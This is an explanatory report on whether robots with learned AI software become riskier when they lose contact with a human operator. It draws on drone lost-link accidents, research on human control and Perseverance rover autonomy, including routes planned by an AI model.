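# Whether robots become riskier when AI is integrated and they operate without a communication link to a human operator

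## What the operator link does and what learned software changes

A robot is a machine that takes in information through sensors, processes it with control software and acts on the result. Many robots have a remote human operator, such as a pilot in a ground station or a technician who watches delivery robots on a screen. The operator link is the communication channel through which that person receives the robot's data and can direct, correct or stop the robot. Links can fail because of problems such as poor coverage or an overloaded network. People also block them by jamming, which is deliberate radio interference that can also block satellite navigation. In space and deep under the sea, a working link may still be too slow for live control.

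Engineers used to write a robot's behaviour rule by rule, but more and more robots now have learned autonomy, the ability to choose actions with software that developers trained on data. Whether a robot becomes riskier when it has learned autonomy and no operator link depends largely on how often it makes a dangerous error and how long the error lasts before someone or something ends it.

### What passes over the link

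*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) divides a remotely operated system into three parts: the operator's interface, the communication link and the robot. Over the link, the robot sends data such as camera images, its position, its battery level and fault messages. It receives commands, which range from a steering angle many times a second to a single permission to continue. It can also receive software updates. For example, iRobot sent new control software to existing owners of its Roomba robot vacuum cleaners, as SlashGear's *Roomba j7+ debuts iRobot's big fix for avoiding cords and pet mess* reported. A robot that stays out of contact for long misses such updates and keeps any defects they would have repaired.

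A communication link can degrade without failing completely. Engineers measure latency (the delay of a message), jitter (the variation in that delay) and packet loss (the share of messages that never arrive). In *TEAR*, Zhang, Liu and Li (2026) increased latency and packet loss in separate trials while a human steered a simulated robot arm to pick up oranges. Higher latency mostly slowed the task. Moderate packet loss had little effect, but severe loss made the arm fail more often.

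How much a robot depends on its link varies with the human's role:

- In teleoperation, a human steers the robot directly from a distance. For cars the usual term is remote driving. When the link drops, nobody is driving.
- In remote assistance, the robot keeps driving itself while a human answers questions or gives hints. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of automated driving, reserves the term for help that a vehicle receives when it meets "a situation it cannot manage".
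- With no contact at all, the robot has only its own software and whatever instructions it carried at the start.

*Tele-Traversability* (2026), a study of ground robots in rough terrain, describes two forms of control between full human control and autonomy. In safeguarded teleoperation, the robot checks each human command and blocks those that would lead to a hazard. In shared control, the human gives a direction and the robot works out the movements.

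Remote assistance is vulnerable to a lost link even though it seems to depend less on one, because the human steps in when the software has reached its limits. Brettin and colleagues give the example of an automated car that stops at a construction site its software cannot handle. A remote operator guides the car in, but the connection degrades halfway through. The operator can no longer control the car properly, and the car's own software is outside the conditions engineers designed it for. Unless someone has planned for that case, the car's behaviour is undefined. It might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

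To plan for losing the operator link, designers give the robot a lost-link routine, a pre-set behaviour that starts when the link fails, such as stopping or, for many unmanned aircraft, flying home. The routine can be very simple. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a real robot arm treated any command older than half a second as stale and held its last position.

### What a human needs besides a link

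The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to protect people in war, examined human control of robots because it was concerned about autonomous weapons. It drew heavily on civilian experience, including through a meeting of independent experts in 2018. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a person supervising an autonomous system needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to act, and a means of acting in order to intervene. For a distant robot, the means of acting is a communication link.

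A working link gives an operator the means to intervene, but it does not ensure that the operator is aware of the situation or has time to act. The link carries images that could provide that awareness, but only if someone is watching them. Even an operator who is watching may have too little time. The ICRC gives the example of a person who cannot take back control of a self-driving car soon enough to brake, and it notes that air defence systems under human supervision have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could switch them off.

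Even a person with all three may fail to act because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The ICRC also warns of a "moral buffer", where operators shift responsibility onto the machine. Physical presence doesn't prevent such failures either. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice disabled the airspeed indicators and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots in control of an aircraft that was still flying normally. They misread what it was doing, stalled it and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had better means of acting than any radio link can give, but they lacked awareness.

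Losing the link therefore adds the most risk when an alert operator would have had time to use it. It adds less than it might seem to when the operator was inattentive or too slow anyway.

### Learned autonomy in a vacuum cleaner

The Roomba shows what changes when software learns. Older models crossed the floor in a pseudorandom pattern, passing over each spot about three times on average, according to IEEE Spectrum's *iRobot Brings Visual Mapping and Navigation to the Roomba 980*. They had no information about what was in front of them, so if a dog had left a mess on the carpet, they drove through it and spread it around the house. Owners knew this and could at least check the floor first.

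The Roomba j7, released in 2021, uses a camera to identify obstacles, including pet waste, and steer around them, according to New Atlas' *Roomba j7 uses a camera to recognize objects*. Apartment Therapy's *Good News* reports that, after pressure and odour sensors had failed, iRobot photographed real pet waste and modelling-clay imitations and trained the recognition software on the pictures. Nobody wrote a rule for what dog waste looks like. The company promised to replace any j7+ that failed to avoid solid pet waste, which is a sign of confidence but not a measure of how often the robot fails.

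The new model should make far fewer of the old mistakes. Its remaining mistakes are harder to foresee, because they depend on how the scene in front of the camera compares with the photographs in the library. An unfamiliar rug or a dim corridor might be enough to cause one. A difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used is called distribution shift. The survey *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (2022) traces the problem to an assumption behind most machine learning, that training data and later data come from the same distribution. In the physical world they often don't, and performance drops, sometimes dangerously.

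*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of ways learning systems cause accidents, also uses a cleaning robot as its running example. Strategies that such a robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. A particular concern in the paper is bad decisions made silently. These matter here because remote assistance often starts with a request from the robot. If its software detects nothing unusual, the robot won't send a request, so even a working link may bring no help.

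Two experiments suggest how large the effect is. *Navigating Robots from Unknown and Uncalibrated Exocentric Cameras via Map Estimation* (2026) tested a simulated robot that navigated with the help of cameras in the room. The robot reached its goal in 86.4% of attempts among types of furniture used to train its mapping software. Among 13 pieces that were new to the software, it succeeded in 74.8% of attempts, and 17.8% ended in a collision. The results for the new furniture varied by about seven percentage points between runs, so the size of the drop is approximate.

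The other experiment was more favourable to learned software. In *Collision avoidance from monocular vision trained with novel view synthesis* (2025), researchers trained a robot in a laboratory and then took it outdoors. It consistently avoided walls and parked cars, though its training scene contained neither. It had trouble with fine structures and partly transparent objects. Learned behaviour can therefore carry over to new places, but it is hard to predict where it will fail.

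Hand-written software has this problem too. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighter jets whose onboard computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, a fault nobody had caught in testing. The ICRC gives the related example of a landmine, which reliably does what its designers intended but has unpredictable consequences because nobody knows who will step on it. According to the ICRC, learning adds uncertainty about the process itself, because the developer does not know exactly what the system has learned. Scharre cites image classifiers that labelled patterns resembling static as animals or objects with more than 99.6% confidence, an error that a human supervisor would hardly think to guard against.

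The newest robots use AI to control their movements as well as to recognise obstacles. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Some of these models are too big for the robot's own computer and run on a server elsewhere, so the robot needs a network connection even without a human operator.

### Where a robot can safely end up

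A lost-link routine has to bring the robot to a safe state, a condition it can reach and hold without endangering anyone. Safe states differ greatly from one machine to another.

The fallback state for a road vehicle is called a minimal risk condition, which SAE J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Even the least risky option available may still be too risky. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier simulation, run by several of the same engineers, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another car behind it. They report that this manoeuvre counted as unsafe under the simulation's assumptions. To stop more safely, the vehicle must perceive its surroundings and choose where to stop, which requires some onboard autonomy.

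On 15 January 2026, a slow, suitcase-sized delivery robot from Coco Robotics stopped on a railway crossing in Miami. A witness said it stood there for about 15 minutes before a passenger train destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. The company told Fox Business (*SEE IT*) that the robot had suffered a rare hardware failure and that human "safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time. The witness said in The Straits Times' *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train* that a delivery driver had already alerted the company, but the train came before anyone intervened. If the hardware could not move, no command from an operator would have helped, and somebody would have had to carry the robot off the rails. Miami-Dade County has since begun to consider rules on where delivery robots may operate and idle (Cabrera, 2026, *New regulations could be coming for delivery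 robots in Miami-Dade County*).

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. It has to land, which takes time, fuel and a suitable place, and something must fly it until then.

Safety engineering for factory machines assumes that cutting the power makes a machine harmless. A fixed arm or a wheeled cart comes to rest, but a two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". The researchers, who work at Siemens, built a small work cell around a humanoid robot, with a light curtain across the open side and a wireless safety channel. If the wireless signal stops, a timer runs out and the robot goes into a balanced standstill. Established methods can certify the kind of sensors and safety controllers they used, up to the point where the controller sends the stop command.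 They found no certified way to guarantee what happens next, because standing still depends on the robot's balancing software.

A humanoid also cannot stop safely from every posture. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes software that estimates whether an emergency stop at that moment would leave the robot upright. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists a safety standard for industrial robots that balance actively, but only as a committee draft.

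The humanoid therefore depends on its balancing software both in ordinary operation and in its fallback, which is to stop. An error in that software can make a stop necessary and also prevent it.

### Damage before correction

Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a way to connect these points. Although his subject is weapons, he starts with autonomous systems in general, using thermostats and cars as examples. In his account, controlling a system requires the operator to be able to predict how it will behave, including the conditions under which it will fail, and to correct it when it does. He treats risk as a combination of the probability of a failure and its consequences.

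The consequences depend on what he calls damage potential: the damage a failing system could do before a human operator could take corrective action. This grows with the inherent hazard of the task and its setting. A toaster can do less harm than a car, and a car on a closed track less than one in a crowded street. It also grows with the time between failure and correction, and here the human's role comes in:

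- With a human "in the loop", the machine stops after each task and waits for approval.
- With a human "on the loop", it carries on unless the supervisor intervenes.
- With the human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene in time. A household thermostat works like this while its owner is away, and the owner learns only on returning whether it did what it should.

The formal category can be misleading. A steering wheel in a self-driving car gives an attentive person real control at low speed, but Scharre calls it "merely the illusion of control" when the person is distracted in dense highway traffic.

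Scharre gives no formula, but a rough measure follows from this argument. Let *r* be the number of dangerous errors in 1,000 hours of operation, and let *t* be the average correction time, which is the number of minutes between a dangerous error and the moment someone or something ends it. Then *r × t* is the number of minutes in those 1,000 hours that the robot spends doing something dangerous. The figures in the following example are invented.

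| Robot (invented figures) | Dangerous errors per 1,000 hours | Correction time, minutes | Minutes of uncorrected danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated, with link | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learned, with link | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixed routine, no link | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Learned, no link | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Learned, no link, able to stop itself | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The fixed routine makes the most errors because it hardly responds to its surroundings, but it is short, and its errors end when it does. The learned robot errs a fifth as often, but without a link it keeps acting on a mistake for half an hour, which makes it three times worse overall than the fixed routine. If the same robot can notice trouble and stop, it is five times better than the fixed routine.

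The fixed routine spends 10 minutes in error per 1,000 hours, so a learned robot that makes one error in that time is safer if its errors last less than 10 minutes on average. Its safety therefore depends heavily on detecting its own errors, and it can miss silent ones. If it catches half its errors in two minutes and the other half run for thirty, the average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 30 = 16 minutes, which is worse than the fixed routine. To break even, it would have to catch a little over 71% of its errors in two minutes.

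The measure treats every minute of danger as equally harmful, so a full comparison would also multiply by the hazard of the task. It works badly for immediate harm. If a robot knocks someone down in the first second, correction time is irrelevant and only the error rate matters. The measure also assumes that the error rate stays the same when the link is lost. I doubt this is true for many real robots, since places without coverage are often unusual in other ways too.

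That assumption is doubtful for many real robots, since places without coverage are often unusual in other ways. Finally, it deals with only one robot at a time. Scharre points out that identical machines are likely to share a software flaw, so many can fail at once, and robots out of contact cannot receive the update that would fix it.

### Two comparisons

The question of whether AI and a missing link make robots riskier contains two comparisons, and they can have different answers.

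One comparison is between a robot with learned software and a pre-programmed robot when both have lost their operator link, which isolates the effect of the software. In the invented example, the learned robot scores either 30 or 2, and the pre-programmed robot scores 10. Learning can therefore make a disconnected robot more or less dangerous, depending mainly on whether its errors end on their own.

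The other comparison is between a learned robot with its link and the same robot without it, which isolates the value of human contact. In the example, the times are 0.5 minutes with the link and either 2 or 30 minutes without it. Losing the link probably raises risk in most cases, but there are exceptions, because a link can also create danger. Scharre mentions two hackers who showed in 2015 that they could remotely take over the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars while the cars were on the road. A remote operator can also give a wrong command.

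Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison of linked and unlinked robots close to this one. A vision-language-action model on a local computer controlled a robot arm that moved small objects onto a plate. Without human help, the arm succeeded in 60% of simulated trials and 50% of real ones. When a human could take over through a link that the researchers repeatedly degraded, success rose to 90% in both settings, with the human in control for only about a fifth to a quarter of the time. Each figure rests on ten trials, and in the real trials a supervisor made some of the switches in control by hand. The experiment also measured task success, not safety. Leaving an object on the table endangers nobody, and an arm that waits for its connection to recover loses only time.

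If a robot running learned software has an accident while out of contact with its operator, that accident alone doesn't show whether the software or the missing link was to blame. Investigators would need to compare the robot's record without a link with that of a pre-programmed robot that did the same job without one to judge the effect of the software, and with the robot's own record while its link was working to judge the effect of the link.

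## Unmanned aircraft that lost contact with their pilots

Armed forces have flown unmanned aircraft for decades and publish some of their accident reports, which show how pre-programmed robots behave without a link to an operator. In the accidents described here, each aircraft had a pre-programmed lost-link routine, and any route it followed was one a crew had loaded.

### From a weak signal to a landing

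A link rarely fails at one clear moment. Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, compare the process to a phone call on a train entering a tunnel: the sound breaks up, a few words still get through, and only later is the call plainly over. The researchers, who work at NASA, study large unmanned cargo aircraft. They describe a sequence that draws on a working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, and on guidance that the US standards body RTCA published in 2023:

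1. The link degrades and a timer starts. The ICAO paper allows 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport, where traffic is dense, and 240 seconds elsewhere.
2. When the time runs out, the aircraft changes its transponder code to 7400. The transponder is the radio device that identifies an aircraft on controllers' screens, and this code means that the link is lost.
3. For a set period the aircraft generally continues on its current route, which gives controllers and nearby pilots time to notice and make room.
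4. The aircraft then begins the second part of the routine. Depending on the plan, it continues to its destination, diverts to another airport or circles at a fixed point.
5. If the link returns, the remote pilot and the controllers agree on how to resume the flight plan. If it doesn't, the aircraft lands by itself. Under the RTCA guidance, an arriving aircraft flies as far as controllers had already cleared it, goes on to the start of the published approach and follows that to the runway.

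Military routines vary more. Some begin with a climb, which can restore a clear line between the aircraft's antenna and the ground station. One Predator B flown by US border authorities was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set course until contact returned. Aircraft typically fly back to base, where a line-of-sight radio can reach them, according to Fern, Rorie and Shively's *UAS Contingency Management*.

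The U.S. Air Force's *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* covers the Shadow, a small surveillance aircraft with a 20-foot wingspan. After losing its link, a Shadow should stay inside its assigned airspace. It may not need a runway, because it has a flight termination system that stops the engine and then opens a parachute. The system works only between 500 and 2,000 feet above the ground.

### Why controllers want to know the route

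Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by looking ahead for conflicts and instructing pilots to change course or height. They can't instruct an unmanned aircraft that has lost its link, so they have to move other aircraft out of its way, and to do that they must know where it is going. Even a sensible turn causes problems if controllers don't expect it, because they have planned the surrounding traffic around a different route. Pilots who fly by sight may have no controller to separate them from other traffic, so they also need the unmanned aircraft to behave as they expect.

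Sakakeeny and colleagues want a lost-link routine to be predictable, to work in many situations, and to bring the aircraft down safely when conditions such as the weather change. Predictability conflicts with the other two aims because a fixed route cannot adapt. Even fixed routes are hard to predict if every operator has a different one. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012), a student project for the research organisation MITRE, identified this problem and argued for standard procedures.

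Fern and colleagues tested how much the choice of routine matters to controllers, using 12 retired controllers who had all worked in the busy Southern California airspace being simulated. Each controller handled ten 17-minute runs with heavy airline traffic and one unmanned aircraft. In some runs nothing went wrong. In others the aircraft lost its link and turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes, or kept to its planned course with a small change of altitude. In still others it had an oil-pressure failure and descended through several traffic routes to make an emergency landing.

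The controllers clearly preferred the aircraft that kept to its course. For safety, efficiency and workload alike, they ranked the late turn second, the early turn third and the emergency landing last. Their performance did not follow this order. Runs had an average of 0.6 cases in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. The average was lowest for the emergency landing, at 0.46, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant.

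Fern and colleagues warn against concluding that the routine makes no difference. The controllers were exceptionally experienced, and every run included an unmanned aircraft, so there was no baseline for comparison. Aviation authorities had also agreed to most of the routines because those routines caused little disruption. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what controllers want but weak evidence of how many conflicts a bad routine would cause.

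In a much larger simulation of conflicts, Sakakeeny and colleagues sent 99 cargo flights into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, 11 on each of nine routes, among the recorded tracks of about 4,700 real flights from the morning of 18 January 2022. For each simulated flight, they counted the other aircraft that came within 1,000 feet vertically and five nautical miles horizontally, then repeated the count with a horizontal limit of three miles. The recorded aircraft could not react, so the count measures how many aircraft a controller or pilot would have had to move rather than the number of near-collisions.

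For flights from the southeast, the standard lost-link route crossed the Dallas area and passed over one of the world's busiest airports. The median flight on this route conflicted with eight other aircraft at the five-mile limit and six at the three-mile limit. Flights that continued on their ordinary flight plan had slightly fewer conflicts, with medians of seven and five. A detour that the researchers drew around the busy area reduced the medians to four and three.

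The straight route was the most disruptive even though it was easy to predict. The detour was just as predictable, because someone had planned it before takeoff, and it halved the number of conflicts without intelligent software on board. The number of conflicts on a single route varied widely with the traffic the flight met, in the most extreme case from zero to eight. The simulation assumed that an aircraft without a link always follows its routine.

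### Three aircraft that left their expected course

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight at Patuxent River, Maryland (FlightGlobal, 2010). The software should have brought the helicopter straight back to land at the airfield, a Navy spokesman said in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead it flew 23 miles north and northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators had no control for roughly 30 minutes, according to ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011). They then switched to another ground station, regained the link and landed the helicopter at a nearby Navy field.

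The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on reporting by Aviation Week, said that a command had apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and that the software then dropped the routine. Switching off the link in a test might never expose such a fault, because it depends on a message arriving at a particular moment.

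The helicopter's transponder did work, signalling that communications were lost, and the Navy stayed in touch with the civil aviation authorities. The helicopter flew at 2,000 feet and did no harm beyond breaching restricted airspace. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* mentions no reported conflicts with manned aircraft.

On 13 September 2009, operators lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2010), citing leaked military documents, reported that it was heading for Tajikistan and that repeated attempts to regain control failed. The Air Force sent an F-15E fighter, whose pilot shot the drone down with a Sidewinder missile. Smithsonian magazine's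 *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* called it the first such case. The wreck hit a mountainside in a remote area, and the Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries.

An unmanned aircraft that loses contact normally circles or returns to base. The Register reported that this Reaper had failed to follow its safety protocols but did not say why. Harwood reported in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* that, shortly after the event, the Air Force did not know how or why its operators had lost control. The case is therefore little help in finding what was wrong with the lost-contact routine. It does show that people can stop a malfunctioning aircraft without the operator link, although this required a fighter within reach and destroyed the aircraft.

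An Army Shadow kept flying after it lost contact with its operators, and nobody knew it was still in the air. Soldiers launched it from Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona on 31 January 2017 and quickly lost their connection to it. Their ground station had a range of about 77 miles. They searched the area and found nothing, and the Army concluded that the aircraft had probably broken up nearby. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found it in a tree in the mountains west of Denver, missing a wing.

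Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* reconstructed the flight from radar data. The Shadow flew east, turned sharply after crossing into New Mexico and headed north. Radar lost it near the Colorado border after five hours and ten minutes, and it covered an estimated 632 miles in all. Its software could have returned it to the launch point. Scharre, whom the newspaper interviewed, thought this emergency programming might have failed and the aircraft had probably kept flying in the direction it last pointed. The sharp turn doesn't fit that explanation very well.

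The Army was still investigating when the article appeared. The known damage was to the aircraft, which CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado* valued at $1.5 million. But the 450-pound machine had come down near a large city, and only luck determined where it fell. The Army has since retired the Shadow, Jennings (2024) reported in *Shadow UAS retires after decades of service*.

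### Wrong routes and half-lost links

Investigators learned more about two other accidents, in which the lost-link routine itself did not malfunction. In one, a distant crew had flown a Reaper's mission and a local crew had taken over to land it. Interference then cut off the signal from the aircraft. About a minute later, the local crew followed emergency procedure and switched off their own signal to the aircraft to start the lost-link routine.

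After losing the signal, the Reaper followed the wrong emergency route. According to the U.S. Air Force accident report, the local crew had tried and failed to send it a new route after the handover, so it followed the distant crew's route, which led away from the airfield. The distant crew had not deleted any of that route's waypoints, and the aircraft had too little fuel to fly through them all and return. It crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the signal was lost.

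In the other accident, on 8 March 2016, an MQ-1B Predator lost only half of its link. Its crew stopped receiving data from the aircraft and assumed that it had also stopped receiving their commands and was running its emergency routine. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the Predator was still receiving commands from a console whose throttle was set to idle. Because it was still receiving commands, the emergency routine never started, and the aircraft descended until it hit the ground.

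A fixed routine also depends on the crew, because it uses the settings they entered before contact was lost. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021), an article from the US Army's safety centre, describes an accident in which soldiers uploaded the lost-link settings incorrectly and failed to point an antenna at the ground terminal. The aircraft ditched when it ran out of fuel.

These accidents don't show how often fixed routines fail, because accidents that lead to an investigation or a headline are a biased sample. The Register calls lost communications a routine event that seldom has serious consequences, and a drone that circles for ten minutes until its link returns is unlikely to make the news.

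These incidents are more informative about correction time. In the earlier invented example, a fixed routine's errors lasted two minutes, but an aircraft can go on making the same error until it lands, someone intervenes or the fuel runs out. The Fire Scout was out of control for about half an hour, the Reaper with the old route flew for more than two hours, and the Shadow flew for more than five. A learned system in the air should therefore be compared with a pre-programmed one whose errors may be rare but can last for hours.

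### Whether replanning on board would help

When a fixed routine works, people who have never dealt with the aircraft can know in advance what it will do. But the routine does not account for anything its programmers left out, so the aircraft may keep to its stored route even if there is a storm on the way or a truck on the runway.

*UAS Concept of Operations and Vehicle Technologies Demonstration*, by Swieringa, Young and colleagues, describes a NASA-sponsored attempt to make the response to a lost link somewhat more flexible. In 2018 the team flew a Centaur, a converted light aircraft that can operate with or without a pilot on board, towards Griffiss International Airport in New York State and deliberately interrupted its link. A safety pilot was on board throughout. In the basic test the Centaur flew to a waypoint, circled for nine minutes and then headed for the runway. A synthetic voice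 announced the aircraft's position and intentions over the radio when the link failed, and again five minutes before it stopped circling.

In another test, an engineer on board placed a simulated storm on the route. The software planned a way around it, and the voice announced a left turn of 20 degrees "for weather". Swieringa and colleagues found such messages largely redundant for controllers when an aircraft follows its stored route, because the remote pilot has to tell them about that route anyway. If the software changes the route, neither the pilot nor the controllers know the new one unless the aircraft announces it. An aircraft that replans its route can therefore remain predictable, provided that its announcements get through.

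Swieringa and colleagues also wanted a controller to be able to stop a landing by voice if something was blocking the runway, but the speech recognition worked in one attempt out of three. Radio noise and variations in controllers' wording make recognition difficult, and an impostor could give a false command. The researchers suggest that a text-based data link between controllers and aircraft might avoid these problems.

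The tests demonstrated a concept but fell well short of proving it safe. The storm was simulated, and the aircraft did not have to detect it. The safety pilot often had to connect the prototype software's output to the aircraft's own systems, because changing the autopilot would have been expensive. Replanning also doesn't require learned software, since programmers can write rules for flying around a storm.

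Better onboard planning would have helped in only some of the accidents. Software that compared the remaining fuel with the length of the route could have warned that the second Reaper would not make it back, and a planner could have skipped waypoints to shorten the route. The Fire Scout already had a suitable plan, but its software abandoned it. The Predator with half a link would have needed to detect that its pilots could no longer see what it was doing. The Air Force's procedures for the Shadow already provide for a parachute that can open automatically when the aircraft leaves its area and the operator cannot intervene. If the Shadow in Arizona had the same provision, it failed to activate, and a more sophisticated planner might also have failed to start.

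## Mars rovers and a helicopter that run without live control

Unlike those aircraft, which had a live link until something interrupted it, a robot on Mars never has one. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres away, according to NASA, and a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to cover that distance. The delay grows as the planets move apart. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, an account of two drives in December 2025, gives a distance of 362 million kilometres and a delay of about 20 minutes.

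An operator who saw a rover rolling towards a hole would be looking at a picture 12 to 20 minutes old, and a command to stop would take as long again to arrive. Even if the operator reacted instantly, the command would reach the rover 25 to 40 minutes after it took the picture. At its usual pace, the Perseverance rover would have driven another 40 to 60 metres by then.

### A day's drive

Perseverance is a six-wheeled, car-sized rover that landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates it. Before a drive, specialists called rover planners study the terrain and the rover's condition and sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that for long drives the planners use satellite images and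 also mark "keep-in" and "keep-out" zones. Planners need these zones because the rover's software detects large rocks and steep slopes but not hazards such as sand, according to a NASA mission blog.

The team runs the commands through a simulation and sends them to Mars over the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas. The rover then carries out the plan alone. A weekend plan can cover three Martian days. The onboard software starts a drive early if the previous task finishes early, and if a drive fails, the software cancels later tasks that depended on that drive. After carrying out the plan, the rover sends back images and measurements, which the planners use to prepare the next one. According to NASA, the planners also use this data to work out why the rover chose one path over another.

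### How Perseverance drives itself

AutoNav, the rover's self-driving software, finds a route between the waypoints. Cameras photograph the ground from two slightly different positions, and the software compares the images to build a height map. Mars Daily reports that the current version scans up to 15 metres ahead. AutoNav lists possible paths, ranks them, and then runs a slower safety calculation on the highest-ranked ones.

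According to *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021), this calculation estimates the lowest and highest position each wheel could take on the ground ahead and assumes the worst combination. From these extremes, the software works out how far the rover might tilt and how close its underside might come to a rock, and it rejects any path that could exceed the limits. If all the top-ranked paths fail, it checks the rest of the list. If it finds no safe path, the rover stops and waits for new instructions. Verma and colleagues regard most of these stops as normal, because the rover has avoided an obstacle that nobody knew about.

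Wheels also slip, so the software draws a box around all the places a wheel might reach after about a metre of driving. The boxes are larger on steep ground, where the rover slips more, and a larger box is more likely to contain a rock or a drop.

*Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) tested the safety calculation on a rover on Earth. The rover's actual tilt and clearance stayed within the predicted limits in 98.74% of cases. Allowing for 15 millimetres of error in the measured heights raised the figure to 100%. The result depends on an accurate map of the ground's shape and does not account for its firmness.

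During the drive, the software also compares the rover's actual tilt with a hard limit eight times a second. It enlarges the keep-out zones as its estimate of the rover's position becomes less certain. On a long drive, the enlarged zones eventually block every path, and the rover stops.

In February 2026, Perseverance used a new method to reduce uncertainty about its position, comparing its own photographs with a satellite map. The processor that does this has faulty memory. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software therefore repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres.

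### What counts as autonomous

Perseverance used AutoNav to evaluate 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it drove in its first Mars year (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, 2023). By 11 October 2026, it had driven 45.22 kilometres, more than 90% of it autonomously (NASA figures, reported in Engadget's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-world driving distance*). The Curiosity rover has completed only about 6.2% of its travels autonomously (IEEE Spectrum, *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars*, 2026).

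The 90% figure includes drives on which the rover could not choose its path. Maimone and colleagues report that, up to 11 December 2025, the rover covered 75.28% of its distance in the mode that lets it steer around hazards. For most of the rest, it followed a path sent from Earth. The team also counts those drives as autonomous if the rover mapped the ground on the way, even though it did not use the map when driving. About three quarters is therefore the better figure for how much of the distance the rover drove itself.

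Little of this autonomy is learned. Engineers wrote the rules for testing a path and set the limits. The software uses data from earlier drives to predict slip, but the data takes the form of a table of expected slip at each angle of tilt, which engineers can read and change.

Researchers have proposed a larger role for machine learning. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) suggests using it to rank the candidate paths. According to a JPL research poster, a neural network would predict which paths are likely to pass the safety calculation, but the rover would still run that calculation on the chosen path before driving. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a model trained on Perseverance's images to predict which ground is easy to cross. The researchers tested it on a rover on Earth, mostly on flat ground with large rocks.

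The engineered limits can shorten a rover's drives. In March 2024, Perseverance reached ground so rough that AutoNav could find no safe path over any significant distance. For two months, planners sent the rover only as far as they could see the ground was safe, and its drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres with AutoNav. The team then ran thousands of simulated drives before letting AutoNav plan routes on steeper slopes. It raised the planning limit from 16 degrees of tilt to 20 and later to 24, but kept the hard limit during a drive at 25.

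### Routes planned by an AI model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove routes planned by generative AI, which NASA calls a first on another world. JPL used Claude, an Anthropic model that interprets images and text. NASA reports that the model analysed satellite images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

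According to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, JPL's engineers gave the model data and experience from years of driving rovers. The company says the model wrote commands in the rover's programming language, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and reviewed and revised its waypoints.

The engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. Anthropic says they needed to make only minor changes. In one place, photographs from the ground showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the human planners divided the route more precisely. Anthropic says the model had not seen those photographs, while NASA says the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, so the two accounts don't quite match.

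Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that the rover's actual track on the second drive closely followed the planned one. The rover was still evaluating alternative paths as it drove, so AutoNav provided a safeguard against bad waypoints.

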